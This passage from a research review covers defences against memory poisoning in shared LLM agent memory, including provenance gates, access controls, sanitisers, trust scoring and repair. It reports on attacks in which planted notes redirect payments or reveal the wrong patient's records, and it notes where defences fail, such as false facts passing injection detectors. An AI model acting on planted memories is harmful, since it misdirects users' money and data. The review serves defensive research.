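PPMF looks only at memories that match the proposed action. Maloyan and Namiot propose a stricter gate, which counts everything that has entered the model's context since the session began. If the model combines inputs b₁ to bₙ into a new piece of text, that text inherits all their sources:

sources(new text) = sources(b₁) ∪ … ∪ sources(bₙ)

The model's own request to use a tool counts as new text, so the model cannot hide a source by paraphrasing it. The gate allows an action that affects the outside world or lasts beyond the session only if every source is trusted or the owner approves the action. The owner must give approval through a separate device that the model cannot control. Each approval covers one exact action and works only once.

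If Alice's assistant reads a newsletter and then pays her usual supplier, PPMF doesn't count the newsletter as a source for the payment, because the account number came from elsewhere. Maloyan and Namiot's gate would require approval, since the newsletter might have influenced the payment without supplying the account number. The gate therefore covers a kind of influence that PPMF misses, but an assistant that reads outsiders' email all day might need approval for nearly every message it sends and payment it makes.

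Nobody has measured that drawback. Maloyan and Namiot prove that their rule holds if the surrounding software meets seven conditions, including that it records every input and that nobody can forge an approval. Their program implements five of the ten checkpoints required by the full design. It passes 42 software tests and blocks the scheduled health check in a simulated version of OpenClaw. They plan to measure attack success and to run 50 ordinary tasks, but have not published results for either.

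Lin and colleagues describe two related designs, TMA-NM and PerMIT. TMA-NM also guards against manufactured agreement, in which one outsider's claim comes back from several places and so seems to have independent support. PerMIT asks the user to confirm the exact value that a tool will use, such as an account number, so that a vague yes cannot authorise a different number.

### The false payment rule under each defence

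In the earlier example, the assistant saved a false note about a supplier's new bank account from Alice's document and used it weeks later when Bob asked it to pay the supplier.

With marking, the software puts tags around Alice's document as a warning, and a cautious model may save nothing from it. But if the assistant writes its notes from its own summary, it no longer sees the tags. If a note is saved, the software can mark it again when Bob needs it. Even then, Bob's request requires an account number, and the marked note supplies one.

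Suppose training ensures that Bob's model never obeys a command in its data field. The note contains no command, so the model still looks up the account as Bob asked and finds the wrong one.

With a fixed plan, Bob's request produces a short list of steps: find the latest invoice, look up the account and pay. The note cannot add a second payment or forward Bob's email to a stranger, but it can still fill in the account number unless the system has a rule against using such notes for payments. If the note is labelled only "company memory", the system may well accept it.

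**PPMF.** The claim came from an outside document and passed through Alice's session, so it gets the lower of the two levels:

min(external, user history) = external < user-confirmed

The payment stops until Bob confirms the account. PPMF would have stopped it even if the record of the outside source had been lost, since user history cannot authorise a payment either. A much simpler rule, that someone must confirm every new account, would also stop it. The source record is still useful because Bob can learn little from a request that contains only "Pay this account?", but he has a reason to telephone the supplier if it adds that the number came from a document somebody sent to Alice.

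Bob could confirm without checking, and PPMF does not protect a user whom the attacker has fooled. Bob has to answer the same question even if the supplier really has changed banks. In Xu and colleagues' tests, honest tasks that lacked a confirmation needed only one to be completed. The tests did not examine whether people grow careless after many requests.

### False facts

The payment example supports a serious objection to this approach, that a false fact can do harm without acting as an instruction. Separating instructions from data still limits the damage. The false account number can misdirect payments to one supplier, whereas an instruction could make the assistant copy Bob's inbox to a stranger while he is asking about something else. Checks on actions protect against more because they also apply to values. PPMF can require a confirmation without detecting that the account number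 is false.

That reply fails when the harm is a wrong answer. In the MINJA experiments, the hospital agent looked up the wrong patient, and PPMF's rules allow external text alone to authorise a read. A nurse could therefore receive the wrong patient's data without being asked to confirm anything. If reads also required confirmation, she would have to approve every search, and the assistant would hardly be worth using.

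A system could instead give less weight to memories from untrusted sources when it writes an answer. Lin and colleagues cite a study in which stronger penalties of this kind restored accuracy after plain false statements had passed a content filter. The penalties could also push out true statements, because useful evidence often comes from outside sources too. For example, a penalty on external sources would apply to a supplier's genuine letter about its new account as well as to a forged one.

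The better remedy is to check important facts against a source that the attacker cannot write to. A payment assistant could take account numbers only from the company's supplier register, never from its own notes. Dash and colleagues similarly recommend that developers define precisely what an agent may store. Checking facts this way works where a reliable register exists, but much of what people want an assistant to remember, such as what a client said on the phone, is written down nowhere else.

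### Instructions from colleagues

Another objection applies only to shared assistants, where colleagues often intend their instructions to last and to cover other people. If the head of accounts tells the assistant that every payment above a certain amount needs a second signature, the assistant should apply that rule to Bob. An assistant that ignored all such rules would lose much of the benefit of shared memory.

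Ranking sources by broad role does not solve this, because Alice, Bob and the head of accounts are all users. Maloyan and Namiot set trust for each combination of person and device, because a group chat can contain both trusted and untrusted people. But their system's single owner decides whom to trust, and trust is all or nothing. If the owner trusts Alice, her mistaken payment rule passes the gate. If the owner doesn't, even her sensible rules trigger an approval request whenever they might influence an action.

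A person's authority at work usually depends on the subject. Alice may decide how to format the monthly report but not where the company sends money. A gate could use such permissions, but someone would have to write them down and update them as people change jobs.

Xu and colleagues tie each confirmation to one user, so Alice's approval of an account would not authorise Bob's payment. This protects Bob from Alice's carelessness, but it also prevents the finance department from approving an account once for everybody. Xu and colleagues did not test memory shared among several users. Lin and colleagues note that PerMIT's formal proof covers only its single-user core, and that extending it to community endorsements requires further assumptions about probability.

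Even correct permissions would not stop an honest colleague's rule from being applied to the wrong task. When Alice defines "last year" as the past 12 months, she is a trusted user with the right to do so, and the software can correctly record that the definition came from her. Xu and colleagues let a confirmation carry limits, such as an expiry date or a maximum amount, but these would not protect Bob's patient count, because the agent only reads data to produce it and reading needs no confirmation.

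## Tests of defences that limit whose text reaches whom

Software can try to keep a stored note out of Bob's context window instead of assessing how much authority the note deserves. It can divide the store between users, separate their conversations, block certain notes from being saved, or remove notes that turn out to be wrong.

### Separate stores and ownership filters

*Isolated but Exposed* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Claude tie every memory to one user's account and keep it from other accounts. Mem0, one of the systems in MemoryDojo, keeps everyone's memories in the same database but labels each one with a user, an agent, a session and an application. When Bob makes a request, the search includes his user label, so the database returns only entries with that label.

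Mudgal and colleagues tested barriers of this kind in MemLeak, the experiment with synthetic users mentioned earlier. As Lin and colleagues report, separate stores, ownership filters and checking each entry's owner after the search could each block other users' entries. MemLeak measured disclosure, so it doesn't show how many wrong payments or wrong answers these measures would prevent. But an entry that never enters Bob's context can't influence his assistant through it, so a barrier that holds should keep out a colleague's planted rules and misplaced preferences as well as her secrets.

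A filter can't fully isolate users from each other's text if developers leave it out of one of the ways to read the store. In *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026), a system called AgentMemory failed the test of isolation between users. According to a later bug report, one of its shared search functions lacked a filter.

*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a working service that divides a customer's agents into groups. About 44% of searches from the wrong group still returned the protected entry. Agents could also read an entry directly if they knew its identifier, because the service checked which customer they belonged to but not which group. The developers then fixed the flaw in direct reads. In a repeat test on 31 May 2026, the service blocked all 36 unauthorised reads and allowed all 36 authorised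 ones.

These failures are a good reason to check ownership again after the search, even if the search already has a filter, to catch entries the filter missed.

Merged notes are harder to protect because they have several owners. If the system combines Alice's private note with a team note and labels the result with only the team's name, the whole team can read Alice's part. Lin and colleagues therefore require a separate check of the entries that went into each merged note. A strict version would show the merged note only to people who may see all of those entries.

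Fully separate stores also lose much of the benefit of sharing. In the experiment by Wang, Unal and colleagues, they brought less than half the gain of a single shared store. Separate stores do not protect against text in the files that coworkers exchange.

### Access rights that change with the work

An organisation can allow some sharing by giving people access to particular parts of the memory. *Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh and colleagues, 2025) represents these permissions as a graph that changes over time. Lin and colleagues describe the graph as linking users and agents to the resources they may use. For example, if Alice joined a supplier project, the software would link her to the project's notes and remove the link when she left.

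Lin and colleagues give a general rule for such systems. In the notation used earlier, R selects the text that the model receives from the store S:

R(S, user, request) ⊆ {m in S : user ∈ scope(m)}

Here m is a stored entry and scope(m) is the set of people who may currently use it. Under the rule, the search may omit entries the user may use, but it may not return any others.

These rights reduce the number of people whose text can reach Bob. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 200 employees share a store and that each has an independent 1% chance per month of causing the assistant to save a harmful rule. The chance that Bob's assistant has at least one such rule to search after a month is:

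1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

If access rights limit his assistant to notes from the eight people in accounts, the chance falls to:

1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.08

The remaining risk comes from the people Bob works with most closely, whose notes are also the most likely to match his requests. Bob is allowed to see both the false note about the supplier's account and Alice's definition of "last year", so access rights would let both through even if the software enforced them perfectly.

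A private note can also become shared later. Lin and colleagues describe MAPLE-Guard, a system that checks notes when they are written, when they become shared and when they are retrieved. They also propose a test of whether an assistant keeps using notes that its user is no longer allowed to see. The test would compare three versions of the same project history, in which a collaborator keeps access, loses it, or loses it and then regains it.

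### Grouping users by task

Patlan and colleagues tried separating text by task instead in MURMUR, the framework in which several people share one conversation. When a user first writes to the agent, a small classifier based on GPT-4o-mini (2024) assigns the message to an existing task or a new one. From then on, the agent receives only messages and tool results from that user's task group. Two travellers who are changing the same booking can still share details, but the agent no longer receives an unrelated conversation about expenses when responding to them.

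The table gives the results for GPT-4.1 (2025).

| Environment | Attack success with grouping | Tasks completed without grouping | Tasks completed with grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 0% | 81.3% | 66.7% |
| Workspace | 0% | 72.0% | 75.1% |
| Airline | 0% | 46.7% | 44.1% |

The Slack environment has only 21 tasks, so the drop there amounts to about three tasks. The changes in the other two environments amount to about one task each, too little to show that grouping helped or hurt. Patlan and colleagues attribute the losses in the Slack and airline environments to classification errors, which cut users off from messages they needed.

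The zeros apply to an attacker who stays outside the victim's group. MURMUR's attacks used a fixed template containing a rule for everybody, and Patlan and colleagues left attacks aimed at a particular group to future work. An attacker who wrote about Bob's supplier payments would have a good chance of joining his group, and the attacker's messages would then be in the agent's context whenever it served Bob. One person could also open several accounts and join a different group with each. To counter this, the researchers recommend strong user authentication and limits on the number of messages, but they did not test either measure.

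Grouping is also poorly suited to preventing honest mistakes. In the contamination experiments by Yang, Li and colleagues, the later tasks were related to the earlier user's rule, so a classifier that groups people by task might well put the earlier and later users in the same group. It could also separate Bob from a rule he ought to follow, such as the head of accounts' rule about second signatures.

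### Cleaning a record before saving it

If colleagues must share a store, the software can try to save only the parts of each record that suit everyone. Yang, Li and colleagues built a sanitiser that uses a language model to rewrite each interaction before it enters the shared store. It keeps the basic request, the facts and the useful steps, and removes personal preferences, special definitions, formatting rules and one user's way of working. If it can't separate the shareable content from the personal content, it saves nothing from that interaction.

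On Slack, the sanitiser reduced the contamination rate from 57% to 6%. It reduced the rate much less for the hospital agent, which saves program code along with each question. All these tests used GPT-4o (2024).

| What carried over | MIMIC-III hospital records | eICU intensive-care records |
|---|---|---|
| A definition | 59% → 28% | 89% → 63% |
| A way to process or present results | 69% → 47% | 67% → 7% |
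| A way of working | 44% → 41% | 64% → 50% |
| All types | 60% → 41% | 71% → 33% |

The difference arises because a rule can remain in the code after the sanitiser deletes the sentence explaining it. In the example of last year's admissions, the sanitiser removes Alice's explanation, but her saved query keeps its start date, and the agent copies that date for Bob.

Some rules sit in one place in the code, such as a rounding function or a date condition, so a program that inspected code could in principle remove them. But a rule to count each patient only once can shape the whole query, including its intermediate totals and the order in which it combines tables. No single line contains that rule, which may be why the sanitiser had so little effect on ways of working.

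The results also depend on how much the agent relies on old code. MIMIC-III has 17 tables, and more than half of its questions require combining three or more. Yang, Li and colleagues suggest that the agent copied more code there because correct queries were hard to write from scratch. This would explain why rounding and similar rules almost disappeared in the intensive-care database but not in MIMIC-III.

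Incomplete cleaning also leaves a plain question followed by a solution that fits only a special case, which is the kind of record that a MINJA attacker tries to create. With Alice's explanation gone, someone inspecting the store is less likely to notice her rule.

The researchers suggest keeping a cleaned description of the task and having the agent write new code each time. They did not test this approach, and it would save less time than reusing stored solutions. Their main results also don't show how often the sanitiser saved nothing, which matters because a sanitiser that left the store empty would prevent all contamination but leave nothing to share.

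### Scoring whether a record deserves trust

Sunil and colleagues, who re-tested MINJA, also built a defence that gives each new record a trust score from 0 to 1. A guard model checks whether the code is safe and relevant to the question. Other tests search for phrases typical of the attack, compare the answer with the known correct one and, optionally, run the code in isolation. The system saves only records with high scores, lowers each score as the record ages, and ignores records whose score falls too low.

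The researchers sent 101 attack messages to two versions of the system, each using one model as both agent and guard. With GPT-4o-mini, the memory check received 23 candidate records and rejected them all. Its decisions covered only two of the attack messages, so most of the rejected records were apparently harmless.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025), the system saved 82 of 151 records, all with a perfect score of 1.0. About two thirds of the saved records (54) contained the attack. The age rule gave no protection in this test either, because every poisoned record was still above the threshold in a simulated retrieval.

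The scores were all far from the borderline, so the guard's confidence was high, but that confidence had little to do with whether a record was true. The defence would probably do worse in a real hospital, where it couldn't compare each answer with a known correct one, because the agent would be used to find answers the hospital didn't already have.

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) obtained better results with a system called AM-Sentry. They attacked office assistants through emails and calendar invitations across 16 scenarios, five memory systems and four models. Without a defence, the assistants stored about 98% of the planted texts, and planted text changed their behaviour about 60% of the time on average. A general prompt-injection detector based on a ChatGPT model recognised 85% of the texts containing orders but only 6% of those containing false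 facts or polite requests.

AM-Sentry therefore scores where a memory came from and what kind of memory it is, as well as how it is worded. In its middle setting, a language model rates each memory's usefulness u, reliability r, type t and origin o from 0 to 1. The software combines the ratings:

U = 0.6u + 0.4r

V = t(1 − o)

It saves the memory if U is above 0.4 and V is below 0.6. V estimates the danger, which is highest for an instruction from an untrusted source. Applying the formula to the suggested ratings gives these results:

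| Proposed memory | t | o | V | Passes the danger test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in an untrusted email | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | No |
| Instruction in a client's email | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Instruction in a colleague's email | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Instruction typed by the user | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | Yes |
| Fact in an untrusted email | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | Yes |

A false bank account number from a stranger would fall in the last row. If the model rated the number essential (u = 1) but unreliable (r = 0), U would be 0.6 and the software would save it. In the tests with GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025), assistants using this setting still stored at least 70% of the planted texts.

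The strictest setting uses a checklist of seven items, including the source, contradictions with other memories and whether anyone could verify the claim. It immediately rejects any text with a low score on possible harm, and a second model checks for signs that the text has manipulated the first model. Under this setting, assistants using GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash stored an average of about 15% of the planted texts. Those using Llama 3.1 8B (2024), which struggled with the checklist, stored 77%.

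AM-Sentry can also screen memories again when the assistant retrieves them. The second screen drops memories that contain instructions from untrusted sources, contradict trusted information or have little to do with the request. With both screens, the attacks changed the assistants' behaviour in under 12% of cases on average with the three stronger models and in 20% with Llama. The second screen made up for much of Llama's weakness in screening memories when they were saved. In the detailed results for A-MEM, the defence had little effect on ordinary recall and tool use, though Llama lost some useful memories.

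Torres and colleagues chose the weights by intuition and didn't test attackers who knew about the defence. Each assistant also had a single, fully trusted user. In a team's store, a hostile colleague would presumably count as a user. Her instructions would then get the best possible danger score in the middle setting.

The strictest setting might stop her, but it could also stop useful rules. Its checklist gives the worst harm score to a memory that could change the agent's behaviour, which is what the head of accounts intends when she introduces a second signature for large payments. The tests of usefulness covered meetings, contacts, deadlines and tasks that depended on them, so they don't measure how many legitimate team rules the defence would reject.

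### Records that do harm only together or later

All of these checks examine one record at a time. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this limitation in *MemPoison*, a benchmark published in July. The invented-name attack by Wang and colleagues, which appeared in May, is also called *MemPoison* but is unrelated.

The benchmark has 1,227 cases in three groups. In the first, one record is harmful by itself. In the second, several records look harmless but do harm when the system retrieves them together. In the payment example, one note might record that the supplier has two accounts, another that the newer account is faster, and a third might give the new number. Records in the third group have no effect until a certain situation arises, such as the preparation of a monthly report.

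The researchers tested ten models, all from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The table shows the average percentage of cases in which the model gave the poisoned answer.

| Defence | Harmful alone | Harmful together | Dormant | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 | 62.6 |
| Preference for reliable sources at retrieval | 43.7 | 17.0 | 71.8 | 52.4 |
| Consistency check at writing | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 20.1 |
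| Language model as judge at writing | 12.1 | 22.4 | 19.2 | 17.8 |
| Sunil and colleagues' screening of inputs and outputs | 14.7 | 31.6 | 39.6 | 30.8 |
| Sunil and colleagues' trust-scored memory | 8.4 | 29.8 | 37.0 | 27.3 |
| Several defences combined | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 | 10.7 |

The consistency check almost eliminated the damage from records that are harmful on their own, but it was less effective against the other two groups. A note about a second bank account may still be harmless when it arrives, so the system would have to reject many ordinary notes to be sure of stopping it.

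Preferring reliable sources at retrieval had little effect overall but worked well against attacks that use several records which are harmful only in combination. These attacks need the complete set, so a defence that drops one record can stop them. For example, if the system retrieved each of three records with an independent probability of 70%, it would retrieve all three only about 34% of the time (0.7³). When the complete set got past the checks at writing and reached the model, the model gave the poisoned answer in 83.6% of cases.

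The combined defence, which checks records both when the system saves them and when it retrieves them, did best. With no attack, it lowered accuracy only from 94.4% to 93.8%. Trust scoring did better in this benchmark than in Sunil and colleagues' own test, but the attacks and models differed. Gao and colleagues did not test access rights or expiry, and the benchmark does not compare what different users of one store may see.

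Checking combinations wouldn't catch Alice's definition of "last year" either, because it can be consistent with everything else in the store.

### Confirmation, expiry and repair

Some harmful text will get through, so an organisation also needs ways to question old notes and undo their effects. The evidence for these measures is uneven.

| Measure | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Confirmation before another user's record is reused | Yang, Li and colleagues suggest it but don't test it |
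| Expiry, or trust that declines with age | Sunil and colleagues built it, but their tests hardly exercised it |
| A log of every decision to save | Sunil and colleagues used one to examine what their system had accepted |
| Rollback to a snapshot of the whole memory | Researchers have tested it in a system called ChronoMem |
| Removal of a source and everything derived from it | Researchers have tested it in LinEra |
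| Repair of only the affected steps | Tests show faster recovery, but some faults return |

An assistant could ask Alice to confirm a note from her document before saving it. If the note gives a new account for a supplier, she might notice that she knows nothing about it. But if the assistant asks whether to remember her definition of "last year", she will rightly say yes. Bob knows whether that definition suits his report, so the assistant should ask him before using it.

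The software also has to identify who is confirming a memory. *memorywire* (2026) describes a review screen on which people approve, reject or delete an agent's memories. The software checks that each memory belongs to the agent under review, so a reviewer can't alter another agent's memory by guessing its identifier. But all reviewers share one access credential, and the software can't yet limit each person to certain agents. The designers plan to add individual identities and permissions.

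An expiry date limits how long a note can mislead people. Alice's exception for one project, for example, could expire when the project ends. But many harmful notes have no natural end date, and a false account number can misdirect a payment on its first day. A fixed time limit would also delete sound advice about tasks that come up once a year.

Keeping the notes that people use most is also risky. Lin and colleagues warn that this policy may preserve hostile entries and discard legitimate ones. The false note about the supplier, for example, would look more valuable each time the assistant retrieved it for an invoice.

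**Logs and deletion.** If a log recorded who supplied each note, which other notes came from it and which answers used it, an administrator could trace the damage from a single wrong payment. Deleting only the original note may not be enough, because the assistant may save the text again from a summary or another copy.

Removing the right records helps. Gao and colleagues took cases in which the model had given a poisoned answer, withheld the planted records and ran the same request again. The answer became correct in 96% of cases with a single harmful record, 89% with records that did harm together and 92% with dormant ones. But the researchers already knew which records to remove, while an administrator would first have to find them and any copies.

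Removing every derived note can make a system worse at answering questions. In the LinEra test described earlier, forgetting 1% of the conversation lowered the question-answering score from 27.8 to 13.8 out of 100 when the model had summarised whole sessions, but only from 31.8 to 30.7 when it had summarised four turns at a time. A team that expects to need repairs would therefore do better to store many small notes, each with few sources.

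**Rollback.** If the administrator can't tell which notes are affected, the software can restore a snapshot from before the attack. But if a team saves 50 notes per working day and discovers the false rule after three weeks, this discards 750 notes, most of them probably sound. A restored snapshot must also respect later decisions about privacy. Lin and colleagues express this requirement roughly as:

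restored store = P(S(t₀))

S(t₀) is the store at the time of the snapshot, and P removes anything people have since deleted or lost the right to see. Without P, rolling back the payment rule could restore a medical note Alice deleted the week before.

Lin and colleagues note that ChronoMem's rollback restores the memory but does not undo effects outside it, so someone still has to call the bank to recover a payment, correct the report or warn the people who received a bad file.

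*MemSecBench* (2026) tests selective repair, which must remove a planted rule and preserve the harmless memories that were there before. Some of its cases concern an organisation's shared memory. In one, an assistant may use a list of volunteers internally but must get confirmation before it gives their names to a partner organisation, and a planted memory interferes with this condition.

According to Lin and colleagues, the benchmark starts the repair from the memory as it was immediately after the planted text entered it, and tests later use of that text separately. The repair therefore begins before anyone has acted on the false rule. A real team would more likely discover the rule after weeks of use, when the assistant had already copied it into other notes.
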